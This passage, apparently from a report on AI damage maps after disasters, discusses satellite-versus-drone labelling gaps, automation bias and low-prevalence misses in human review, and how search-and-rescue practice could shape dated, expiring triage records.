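Some of the trouble with rough maps comes from the pictures themselves. The Texas A&M group's 2025 audit, *Now you see it, Now you don't*, covers 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The satellite pictures were taken no more than five days before or two days after the drone pictures. People labelled both sets using the Joint Damage Scale and the same building outlines. Those who labelled the satellite pictures did not see the drone pictures or their labels.

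The drone and satellite labels differed for 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of several estimates. Buildings had about two satellite pictures each on average, and for this estimate the researchers chose a satellite label that matched the drone label whenever there was one. When they instead used the satellite picture closest in date to the drone picture, which is more realistic, the labels differed for 32%.

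The satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20.43% relative to the drone labels. Both sets had about the same number of "destroyed" labels, but the drone set had more than twice as many "major damage" labels. The workflow in Rolling Fork had a similar weakness. An agency that relies on satellite pictures should therefore expect to find most of the flattened houses, but be much less confident about houses still standing with part of a wall or roof gone.

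The researchers compared 16,261 pairs of satellite pictures of the same buildings and found different labels in only 7.4% of them. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the type of picture rather than from inconsistent labelling. However, the committee had reviewed all the satellite pictures of a building together, which probably made those labels more alike.

Nobody checked either set of labels on the ground. The drone labels are probably closer to the truth for roof damage, because the pictures are sharper, but they could overstate some kinds of damage. Both sources could miss flooding inside a house. The 20.43% is therefore not the share of damaged buildings that a satellite misses. Manzini and Gottron report that the group is now comparing drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian, which could provide that kind of figure.

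The audit ends with four recommendations:

1. Developers should test a system against the kind of truth that its users need. If the map will guide building inspections, this means inspectors' findings and not labels read from other pictures.
2. They should design and judge the model and the people using it as one system, including how people read the output and what they decide.
3. Models should express the uncertainty that comes from the type of picture, instead of giving each building a single label from a single view.
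4. Those who supply the maps should tell decision-makers that aerial labels can differ from ground assessments, and people should oversee the models.

The third recommendation would change triage the most. For a house that looks intact from a satellite, the map might show a 15% chance of damage visible from a drone, instead of "no damage". An agency could then decide whether that chance is low enough to skip a visit. To produce such numbers for ground damage, developers need the inspection data that the first recommendation calls for. The fourth recommendation depends heavily on what the people overseeing the model can see.

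### Damage that the picture does not show

A reviewer who works from the same picture as the model can correct it only where the picture contains the evidence. A person may recognise a tarpaulin that the model took for an intact blue roof, but neither can see flooded rooms under a sound roof. If the reviewer agrees with a "no damage" label on such a building, that agreement is no further evidence that the building is undamaged, though a record of the review makes the label look more reliable.

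| Why the label is wrong | Can a reviewer with the same picture correct it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread visible damage | Usually | A second reviewer |
| The outline is in the wrong place | Yes, if the outline appears over the picture | Better alignment before the model runs |
| The picture is too coarse | No, but the reviewer can withhold the label | A sharper picture |
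| The damage is inside or under the roof | No | A phone call or ground inspection |

Even a sharp picture can leave a reviewer unsure of the damage. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* uses drone pictures from Hurricane Michael and merges minor and major damage into one class because the two are hard to tell apart from the air. It may also be unclear whether a heap of timber is what remains of a house on that spot or debris the storm carried from another street. A reviewer could often tell which by checking a picture taken before the storm.

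So a second review is most useful when the reviewer has different evidence. When a satellite-based map screens out a building, a reviewer with a drone picture can find damage that reviewers of the satellite picture would miss, however many of them checked it. An agency can't fly a drone over every screened-out building, but it could cover neighbourhoods where the map shows some destroyed houses and labels the rest undamaged. Based on the audit, some of the houses labelled undamaged are likely to have partly collapsed walls or roofs.

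The Florida review was well suited to catching misread pictures, misplaced outlines and unusable resolution. Without ground inspections, nobody knows how many of the buildings that reviewers accepted as undamaged were actually damaged. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet meaningfully measured how the system affected the response.

### Houses demolished after Hurricane Laura

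People can also misread drone pictures when no model is involved. Hurricane Laura struck south-west Louisiana in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2025 audit, citing a National Academies study, reports that officials in Lake Charles treated drone pictures as an adequate substitute for physical inspection. People labelled the damage wrongly, which led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired, at great cost to the owners and the agencies. The agencies afterwards refused to use virtual inspections for future events.

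These were false alarms, which do little harm only if each flag leads to an inspection. In Lake Charles, imagery had replaced the on-site inspection, so no inspector caught the mistake before the demolition. Lowering the threshold for flagging a building, in order to catch more damaged ones, is therefore reasonable if every flag leads to a visit but dangerous if flags lead directly to demolition orders.

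Remote assessment after the same storm also produced errors in the other direction. According to the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), FEMA moved damage assessments and help with aid applications from in-person to remote during the pandemic, and as a result some Louisiana residents did not receive money they were eligible for. The report doesn't separate the effect of the assessments from the effect of the application process, so it doesn't show how many of these people had damage that an assessor missed.

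The pandemic kept assessors away in 2020, so a normal round of inspections was not an alternative to drone imagery. In Alabama, FEMA staff and insurers worked from owners' photographs, and people who spoke to the National Academies disagreed sharply about whether this had helped or hindered claims. An owner's photograph can show a soaked wall or a cracked ceiling that a drone would not record, but only if the owner has a camera and knows what to photograph.

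An agency can use remote images to decide whom to visit first and still require a ground inspection before it demolishes a house or rejects a claim for lack of damage. This would require far fewer inspections than there are buildings on the map, since most owners will neither face demolition nor file a claim. The safeguard wouldn't cover people who never file a claim, so it can't replace checks on the buildings the map has screened out.

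## Experiments on what people overlook when a machine raises no alert

People who check buildings that the AI has screened out have to find damage that the map does not mark. Pilots, radiologists and airport screeners face the same difficulty when a computer aid fails to report a problem, and psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1990s. Much of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people can favour a machine's output even when other information contradicts it.

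Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not report it, as when an official sends nobody to a collapsed house because the map did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as when an official has a sound house demolished because the map marked it "destroyed". Some training reduces commission errors but not omission errors.

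### Six events that the aid did not announce

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without a computer aid on the same events. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment.

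Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events on the screen. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail, but that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

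| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them contradicted each one.

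On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events. A note saying that a damage map may miss buildings is unlikely to be enough, since these students had a similar warning and still missed two events in five.

Students who had the aid did better overall (last row of the table), which supports using it, but the benefit depends on how often the aid fails. The aid raised performance by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered performance by about 38 points on events it did not announce. At those rates, it would stop helping overall once it failed to announce about a quarter of events. This figure is rough because Skitka scored the two types of event differently and people would probably rely less on an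 aid that failed so often. The system in the example town fails to flag 40% of damaged buildings, but it may still be worth having. The students could watch every gauge without help, while few agencies can check every building.

Skitka's group then tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The group told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught others about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and having a partner, the type of training and the prompt made no significant difference. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in their published account.

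The second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so a reviewer with no other duties might do better. The "Verify" prompt had a more basic flaw, because it appeared only with an instruction and so could not remind anyone to look when the aid gave none. Similarly, a damage map that asks users to confirm each flagged building does not remind them to check the unflagged ones.

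*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

### Unmarked targets and unmarked cancers

Damage review is more like searching a picture than watching gauges. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) studied how computer cues affected the attention of 16 military personnel looking for camouflaged targets in simulated terrain. In the series of experiments that includes this one, cues laid over the scene on a head-mounted display helped people more than similar cues on a separate display. The overlay also made small targets without a cue harder to detect, but this effect was smaller than the benefit. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, also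 found that useful cues drew attention to themselves and impaired the search for other targets. Coloured outlines on an aerial picture could have a similar effect on someone scanning a whole street, but would matter less to a reviewer who sees one building at a time.

The closest parallel to a screened-out building is a mammogram on which software has failed to mark a cancer. An earlier British trial had found that marking software made no significant difference to readers' average performance, but the trial included few cancers the software had missed. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (CAD stands for computer-aided detection), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases to estimate how often readers make the wrong decision when the software misses a cancer. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included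 many cancers the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table shows how often readers correctly called the patient back for further tests.

| Cancers | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

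Experienced readers judged six of these cancers practically undetectable. When the researchers excluded them, the figures for unmarked cancers became 33% with the software and 54% without it, but only five unmarked cancers remained. The researchers also hadn't assigned readers to the two groups at random, so part of the gap for unmarked cancers could reflect differences between the groups. The group with the software did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers, which missing marks can't explain, though that smaller gap may be due to chance.

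A second mammography study found a smaller effect in the same direction. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms Meaning Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that, among cancers the software did not mark, doctors found 37.4% without the software and 30.1% with it. Among cancers it did mark, the rates were nearly the same (82.7% and 83.1%).

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no mark, or may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Relying on the software in this second way can be reasonable. In the example town, a building chosen at random has a 10% chance of being damaged, but a screened-out one has a 4.5% chance, so the missing flag is evidence that the building is undamaged. But if the agency treats the reviewer's answer as an independent check, it counts the model's evidence twice.

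Some readers seem not to have noticed how badly the software performed. It missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion in both, and five found its marks more useful than before.

In a more recent experiment, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists simulated AI ratings of mammograms. When the AI rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced ones rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. Most of these were commission errors, in which the radiologist followed a wrong rating.

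By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that people were more willing to overrule AI than a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The AI found as many cancers as human readers did, so the second readers may have been correcting false alarms more than missed cancers.

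### Why rare damage is easier to miss

Reviewing screened-out buildings is hard even without an AI label, because few of them are damaged. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people searching pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarises their main result, that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

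People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they need much more evidence before they answer "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this shift, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

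Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates the two factors. The quantity d′ measures how different damaged and undamaged buildings look to the reviewer, and c measures how strongly the reviewer leans towards answering "undamaged". With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

share of damaged buildings found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of undamaged buildings wrongly reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

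Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 looks through the town's 8,950 screened-out buildings, 400 of them damaged.

| | Damaged buildings found | Undamaged buildings wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| No leaning either way (c = 0) | 358 (89%) | 903 (11%) |
| Leaning towards "undamaged" (c = 1) | 240 (60%) | 105 (1%) |

The reviewer distinguishes damaged from undamaged buildings equally well in both cases. The tendency to judge buildings undamaged leads the reviewer to miss 118 damaged buildings but saves about 800 wasted visits, so it isn't simply a mistake. Without it, teams would make nearly eight extra visits for each extra damaged building found, compared with about 22 if they picked screened-out buildings at random. An agency that considers eight visits worthwhile should tell its reviewers so, because otherwise they will decide for themselves how readily to judge a building undamaged.

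A better model makes the reviewer's job harder because damage becomes rarer among the buildings it screens out. If the town's system found 90% of the damaged buildings instead of 60%, 100 of the 8,650 screened-out buildings would be damaged, or 1.2% instead of 4.5%. Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in people's decisions, so the reviewer would probably miss a greater share of the remaining damaged buildings. Far fewer damaged buildings would go unnoticed in total, but the agency should not assume that its reviewers are as reliable as before.

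People also tend to miss the rarest types of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but 27% of those that appeared in under 0.15%. A reviewer could therefore find most torn roofs but overlook rarer damage, such as a house that has sunk onto its ground floor.

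Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for such targets and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, short shifts might help more than a reminder to be careful. Other misses happen when people press the "absent" key too quickly out of habit. People in laboratory searches often catch these slips when they can correct their last answer, so review software should have an undo button.

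None of these experiments tests disaster triage. The participants were students, pilots, soldiers, radiologists and game players, and none of them looked at damaged buildings. The direction of the results probably carries over, because omission errors and the low-prevalence effect appear in such different tasks and among professionals, but the size of the effects does not. Skitka's students could find every event on instruments that were always right, whereas a damage reviewer often has a picture that doesn't show the damage. Experimenters also often tell participants after each answer whether it was right, which enlarges the low-prevalence effect, according to Caruso and colleagues. Damage reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the effect on them could be smaller.

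### Reading before the AI result appears

An agency can have someone judge each building before the AI result appears, but telling people to do this is not enough. The readers in Alberdi's study had instructions to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's output, and they still did badly on cancers the software had not marked. So the review software has to withhold the AI result until the reviewer has entered an answer.

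People who judge an image before seeing the AI's answer may still change a correct answer afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted medical images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Students' accuracy also fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease, although it rose overall. So an early reading helps catch sites the model misses only if the first answer stays on record. If a reviewer judges a building damaged and the model labels it undamaged, the building should go to a second person or onto the visit list, even if the reviewer later changes the answer.

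Entering an answer first adds only seconds if someone was going to look at the building anyway. But a full reading of the example town would still take 83 hours at 30 seconds per building, and settling disagreements would take more time. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial, AI replaced one of two independent human readers. This preserved cancer detection and halved the number of human readings, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

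### Hiding the AI label during an audit

In an audit, the reviewer never needs to see the AI label. Alberdi's experiment is the closest evidence for hiding the label, because readers who didn't see the software's output found more of the cancers the software had missed. They also called back slightly more healthy patients (14% versus 10%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Hiding the label achieves little if reviewers know that every building in the batch was screened out, so the agency can mix in flagged buildings. Suppose an audit covers 500 screened-out buildings, of which about 22 are damaged, and the agency adds 250 flagged ones, of which about 143 are damaged. Damage then appears in 22% of the batch instead of 4.5%, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. The agency must exclude the added buildings when it calculates the false omission rate.

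At 30 seconds each, the original 500 buildings take just over four hours and the extra 250 take another two. The added buildings may not help with every kind of damage, because they show damage that the model could recognise, and the buildings it missed may look quite different.

### Inserting buildings known to be damaged

Airports already insert test cases with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who detect it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. The detailed performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily work out which settings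 help.

Becker's team tested the idea on students searching for letters. Each block mixed 250 real pictures, 10% of which contained a target, with 50 inserted pictures that had known targets. In one experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two letters appeared in 80% of the inserted pictures.

| Share of real targets found | Without inserted pictures | With inserted pictures |
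|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter inserted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% (not significant) |
| Both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |

The inserted pictures mainly helped people find the letter that had appeared in them often. In another of the experiments, eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling that letter, which may explain why. An agency that inserts only pictures of flattened houses may therefore train its reviewers to look for flattened houses. It would do better to insert pictures of buildings that the model screened out but ground inspectors later found damaged. This requires inspection records from the current disaster or a similar one.

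Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms. In Becker's experiments, false alarms stayed at about 2% or below. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no higher sensitivity than having two people screen each case. This comparison leaves open whether test cases would help an agency that can afford only one reviewer per building.

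Inserting cases takes much less time than adding a second reviewer. Becker's students had 20% more pictures to examine and took about 5 to 8% longer to decide that a real picture contained no target. At the same rates, an audit of 500 buildings would take roughly an hour and a quarter longer, while a second reading would add more than four hours. Someone also has to prepare the inserted cases and remove them afterwards, because they show buildings from another disaster and no team should be sent to them.

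The agency can give reviewers feedback on the inserted buildings, since it knows the correct answers for those. It should not confirm each "undamaged" answer on the other buildings, because reviewers would learn from a long run of confirmations that damage is rare. Caruso and colleagues explain the stronger effect under constant feedback in this way.

### Making reviewers answerable for misses

The evidence on accountability is inconsistent. Skitka's group reported in 2000 that making students accountable improved their performance on simulated flight tasks. But in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. The researchers did find a difference between pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance and those who didn't. However, this feeling wasn't experimentally assigned, so careful pilots may simply have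 been more likely to report it.

An agency can't hold anyone accountable for misses it never discovers. If it waits for complaints, it will blame only the reviewers who missed damage to buildings whose owners can phone in. To judge reviewers fairly, it needs to inspect buildings they accepted as undamaged, or measure their results on test cases inserted into their work. It should separate misses where the damage was visible in the pictures from those where it wasn't.

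Holding reviewers accountable adds almost no time at the desk but can create a lot of work in the field. A reviewer whom the agency penalises only for misses has an incentive to report doubtful buildings as damaged. In the signal detection example, moving from the cautious leaning to none produced about 800 more wasted visits, which would take one team 20 days at 40 visits a day. The agency can limit this by penalising false alarms too, with a stated number of wasted visits counting as much as one missed building.

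## How search teams record areas where nothing was found

When a reviewer finds no damage in a picture of a screened-out building, one look is not enough evidence to record the building as "clear." People who search for lost hikers, missing ships or earthquake survivors also have to decide what to record when they find nothing. They can calculate how much an unsuccessful search should lower the odds that the person or ship is in that area, and earthquake teams mark buildings to show the next team who searched them and what they found.

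### How much an empty search lowers the odds

The mathematician Bernard Koopman laid the foundations of search theory for the US Navy during the Second World War, when the target was often a submarine. Its central quantity is the probability of detection, the chance that a search would have found the target had it been there. Modern land search manuals apply it to missing people. For a searcher who covers an area more or less at random, Koopman's formula is:

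probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C), where C = sweep width × distance travelled ÷ area

Sweep width is the effective width of the strip a searcher covers. It is smaller in fog, in thick undergrowth or when the target is small. If the sweep width is 20 metres and the searcher walks 10 kilometres in a wood of 0.2 square kilometres, the coverage, C, is 1 and the probability of detection is 63%. Walking twice as far raises the probability only to 86%, because much of the extra walk crosses ground the searcher has already covered.

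For a damage model, the equivalent is sensitivity, so an unflagged building is like a wood that someone searched without finding anybody. If p is the chance of damage beforehand and d is the probability of detection:

chance of damage after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

With p at 10% and d at 60%, the chance falls to 4.3%. Out of 1,000 buildings, 100 are damaged and the search finds 60 of them. It finds nothing at the other 940 buildings, 40 of which are damaged. The example town's false omission rate is slightly higher, at 4.5%, because the system there also flags some intact buildings, which leaves fewer intact buildings among those it screens out.

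If a lost hiker is equally likely to be in either of two valleys, searching one with a detection probability of 60% and finding nothing lowers the chance that the hiker is there to 29% and raises the chance for the other valley to 71%. However, finding a house intact doesn't make damage next door more likely, and usually makes it a little less likely because damage clusters.

A second empty search with the same 60% detection rate lowers the chance from 4.3% to 1.7%, but only if it is independent, meaning that it still has a 60% chance of finding each damaged building the first search missed. Repeat searches often aren't independent. The table compares independent searches with two other cases in which the first search also finds 60% of damaged buildings. In the middle column, the method can never find a quarter of the damaged buildings but finds each of the others 80% of the time. In the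 last column, it always finds the same 60% and never finds the other 40%.

| Empty searches | Independent | A quarter undetectable | 40% undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |

If the damage is under the roof, two people reading the same satellite picture are likely to both miss it, so the second reading does little to lower the chance that damage was missed. A phone call or a visit can also fail, but for different reasons, so it lowers that chance much more.

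The update also depends on the kind of damage. In Rolling Fork, the workflow flagged 90% of the destroyed buildings but only about 15% of those with major damage, so a missing flag was much stronger evidence against destruction than against major damage. If a building there had a 10% chance of being destroyed, the missing flag would lower that to 1.1%. A 10% chance of major damage would fall only to 8.6%.

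### From wide-area assessment to total coverage

International teams that search collapsed buildings follow guidelines from the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), a network with a secretariat in the UN's humanitarian office. INSARAG launched a new edition in July 2026, but the 2020 edition applies until the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

INSARAG's *Annex B20* (2020) divides the work into five levels of assessment, search and rescue.

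| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Local authorities, UN assessors and the first teams to arrive survey the whole affected area and divide it into sectors |
| 2 | Teams make a fast, methodical pass through their sector to find sites where they might rescue someone alive |
| 3 | Teams work fairly quickly through an assigned site to save as many lives as they can |
| 4 | Teams search deeper into the structure for people in the remaining spaces |
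| 5 | Teams cover the whole site, usually to recover the dead |

The levels let a coordinator distinguish a street that someone drove down from a building that a team took apart, but they describe thoroughness in words and don't give a probability of detection.

Triage is part of level 2. According to INSARAG (2020), a coordination cell uses the teams' assessments to list sites in order of priority and decide which team goes where. The ranking depends first on what is known about victims, and then on the building and on practical constraints. Category C, for example, covers sites where people may be alive but nobody has confirmed it. The cell also considers factors other than the category, so people can already depart from the ranking.

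The review that followed the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria shows that practitioners are not satisfied with this system. INSARAG's *GRG Items and Current Status* (2025), a draft list of points under review, includes proposals to split category C in two and to add an estimate of the probability of survival. Both were unresolved in February 2025. By October, INSARAG (2025) had opened a consultation on triage and planned to move the categories from the operations volume to a separate handbook for coordinators. Estimating the probability of survival would bring worksite triage closer to search theory, but a team at a collapsed block has little data on which to base an estimate.

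### Marks on the wall

Search teams also paint their results on buildings. Under the 2020 guidelines, they put a worksite number only on sites where a live rescue may be possible. An unmarked building could therefore have been searched already or never reached, and the next team may search it again. Similarly, a blank area on a damage map may or may not have been assessed.

INSARAG's *Annex B26* provides a rapid clearance mark. A team can mark a building "clear" only if it can search the whole building quickly or has strong evidence that no live rescue is possible there. The mark is equivalent to level 5, the most thorough level on INSARAG's search scale. A satellite model's "no damage" label meets neither condition and comes closest to level 1, a survey for deciding where to look. A map that calls such a building "clear" therefore overstates how thoroughly it has been checked.

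The marks also keep earlier counts visible. Under a "V" for victims, "L-2" means two confirmed live victims. When rescuers bring one out, they cross out "L-2" and write "L-1" below it, so the next team can see both counts.

American teams use their own system, in which searchers paint one diagonal line when they enter a building and cross it with another when they leave, so that others can tell a search in progress from a finished one. An example in the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Urban Search and Rescue Markings and Signals* also shows the team, the date, two times half an hour apart and two live victims. In New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, searchers also marked many houses "NE", for "no entry". A zero beside those letters meant only that they had seen no victims from outside.

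A search mark can be wrong or illegible, and a team in a hurry may not leave one. INSARAG's reviewers considered an item on the definition of a completed worksite but dropped it after consultation. Still, the marks keep the result of a search together with its source and date, which a column of "damaged" and "undamaged" labels does not.

### When a site is worth a visit

Knowing that a building has a 4.3% chance of damage doesn't settle whether to send anyone. That also depends on what a visit costs and what it could prevent. Let p be the probability that the site needs attention, L the loss that a visit would avoid if it does, and c the cost of the visit. Staying away costs p × L on average, and going costs c. So a team should go when:

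p × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ L

If the avoidable loss is 50 times the cost of a visit, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A building at 4.3% after one empty search is therefore worth a visit, but not once a second, independent search has lowered the chance to 1.7%.

The rule applies when a visit is certain to reveal the problem. If inspectors find only 80% of the damage, the expected benefit shrinks by a fifth and the cut-off rises to 2.5%. A phone call that costs a twentieth as much as a visit and reveals half of the problems has a cut-off of only 0.2%, so an agency can sensibly phone many places that it would not visit.

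L has to mean the loss a visit could prevent, not the total loss. A visit can't save people who died when their house collapsed. For someone alive under the rubble, L is enormous at first and falls within days. For a family living below a cracked wall, it may stay high for weeks. A dialysis centre has a larger L than a garden shed, so it deserves a visit even when damage is much less likely.

Managers can decide whether a visit is worthwhile without putting an exact number on the avoidable loss, which they may reasonably say nobody can do in the middle of an emergency. At a 4.5% chance of damage, they only have to judge whether finding one damaged building is worth more than about 22 trips. Setting any threshold on a damage map involves this judgement, even if the manager never chooses a number.

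### Why a low rank means "deferred"

The 2% cut-off holds when there are enough teams. When there are too few, a visit to one site also costs the chance to visit another. INSARAG counted 58 classified international teams in the whole world in October 2025, and local inspectors are usually scarce after a large disaster too. If V is the net benefit of the best visit that a team would have to give up, the rule becomes:

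p > (c + V) ÷ L

In the example town, 57% of the flagged buildings are damaged. With a loss of 50 and a visit cost of 1, visiting a flagged building has an expected benefit of about 28.6 and a net benefit of 27.6. A team gives up that net benefit if it visits a screened-out building while flagged ones are waiting. The cut-off for visiting a screened-out building is then (1 + 27.6) ÷ 50, or 57%, far above the 4.5% of screened-out buildings that are damaged.

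Once the teams have visited all the flagged buildings, V drops and the cut-off moves back towards 2%. The screened-out buildings are then worth a visit, even though nothing has changed there, because their low rank reflected a shortage of teams rather than evidence that they were safe.

Visiting all 8,950 screened-out buildings would cost 8,950 units, find 400 damaged ones and avoid a loss of 20,000 units. On these figures the agency should ask for more inspectors, but recording the unvisited buildings as "clear" would hide the reason for the request.

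A triage system could therefore separate two groups that most maps would merge. A building above the 2% cut-off but below the current one is "deferred", and a team should visit it when one is free. A building below 2% is "no visit planned on present evidence". If funds run out while buildings are still deferred, the agency can at least report how many of them it has not visited.

### A dated result in place of "clear"

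Search practice suggests a better record for AI triage, though not a complete one. The right-hand column below is a proposal that adapts established marks and adds features they lack.

| Part of the record | Established in search and rescue | Proposal for AI triage |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked | The team's code | The model, its version and the picture it used |
| When | The date, and in the US system the times | The date of the picture, not of the computer run |
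| How thoroughly | A level or mark with a defined meaning | A detection rate for each kind of damage |
| How long it holds | No expiry time on the mark | A time when the site returns to the queue |
| What changes it | Teams cross out old victim counts and add new ones | Listed events that reopen the site |
| Who decides | A coordination cell assigns the teams | A named person who can override the ranking |

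For Rolling Fork, the record of an unflagged building could have read: "Not flagged by satellite model, picture of 25 March, finds about 90% of destroyed buildings and 15% of those with major damage." Nobody had those rates on the first day. The record should list the detection rate as "not measured" until the agency has estimated it by inspecting a random sample. If the agency uses a rate from another disaster, the record should name that disaster. A building hidden by cloud stays marked "unknown", because the model hasn't searched it.

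There is a sensible case for shorter labels, because a driver with a list of 40 addresses won't read three lines about each. INSARAG's plans for its coordination software after the Turkish response also include collecting less data and simplifying paper forms. The software can fill in most of these fields automatically, and the list can show just "not flagged", which is hardly longer than "clear", or "deferred", with the details one tap away.

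#### Expiry

A satellite picture shows a building at one moment. Rain can bring down a weakened ceiling the next day, and small aftershocks can widen cracks. If a building has a 1.7% chance of being damaged after two independent empty searches, and one intact building in 1,000 becomes damaged each day, its chance of damage passes the 2% cut-off after about two and a half days. That would be a reasonable time for the search results to expire.

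How long a result should stand before it expires depends on what the map is for. A rescue team may need results to expire after a few hours, because a week would be too late for anyone trapped. An office deciding which houses are habitable could allow several days. When a result expires, the building goes back into the queue at its current probability, but nobody is obliged to visit it at once.

If intervals are so short that the records for thousands of buildings expire every morning with no team available, staff will learn to ignore the warning. Longer intervals for sheds and warehouses, and shorter ones for clinics and occupied blocks of flats, would keep the overdue list short enough for someone to act on.

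#### Reopening

Some events should reopen a site before its result expires. If a strong aftershock damages 3% of the buildings that were still intact, a building's chance of being damaged rises from 1.7% to 4.7%, and it is worth a visit again. The software can apply this increase to every building in the zone of strong shaking whose latest picture was taken before the aftershock, since that picture can't show the new damage.

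A call changes the estimated chance of damage for only one building, but can raise it much further. If people call about 20% of damaged buildings and 1% of undamaged ones, a call raises a screened-out building's chance of damage from 4.5% to about 48%, close to the 57% for flagged buildings. An operator who gets a call about a building marked "clear" should therefore move it up the list rather than reassure the caller, because the call is better evidence than the marking.

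Other triggers could include a new picture, a team's report of serious damage next door, or the discovery of a fault in the model. Recording the model's version and the picture helps an agency find the buildings a fault affected. At Dekle Beach, where a reduced-resolution drone picture spoiled a whole batch of labels, such a record would let an agency reopen all the affected buildings together.

#### Override

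The record should also name someone who can send a team to a low-ranked site without proving that the model is wrong. A fire chief may know that a block has an illegal extra storey, or that an unflagged hall is full of people sheltering from the storm. The model doesn't have this information, which changes p or L. If several people share a job title, the record should give the person's name as well as the title, because each of them may expect another to act.

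Overrides can also do harm. When an official diverts a team, another site has to wait, and residents with influential friends may find it easier to get a visit. An official who overrides the model should therefore enter a one-sentence reason, and the record should keep the model's original result beside it, much as rescuers leave the crossed-out number on the wall.

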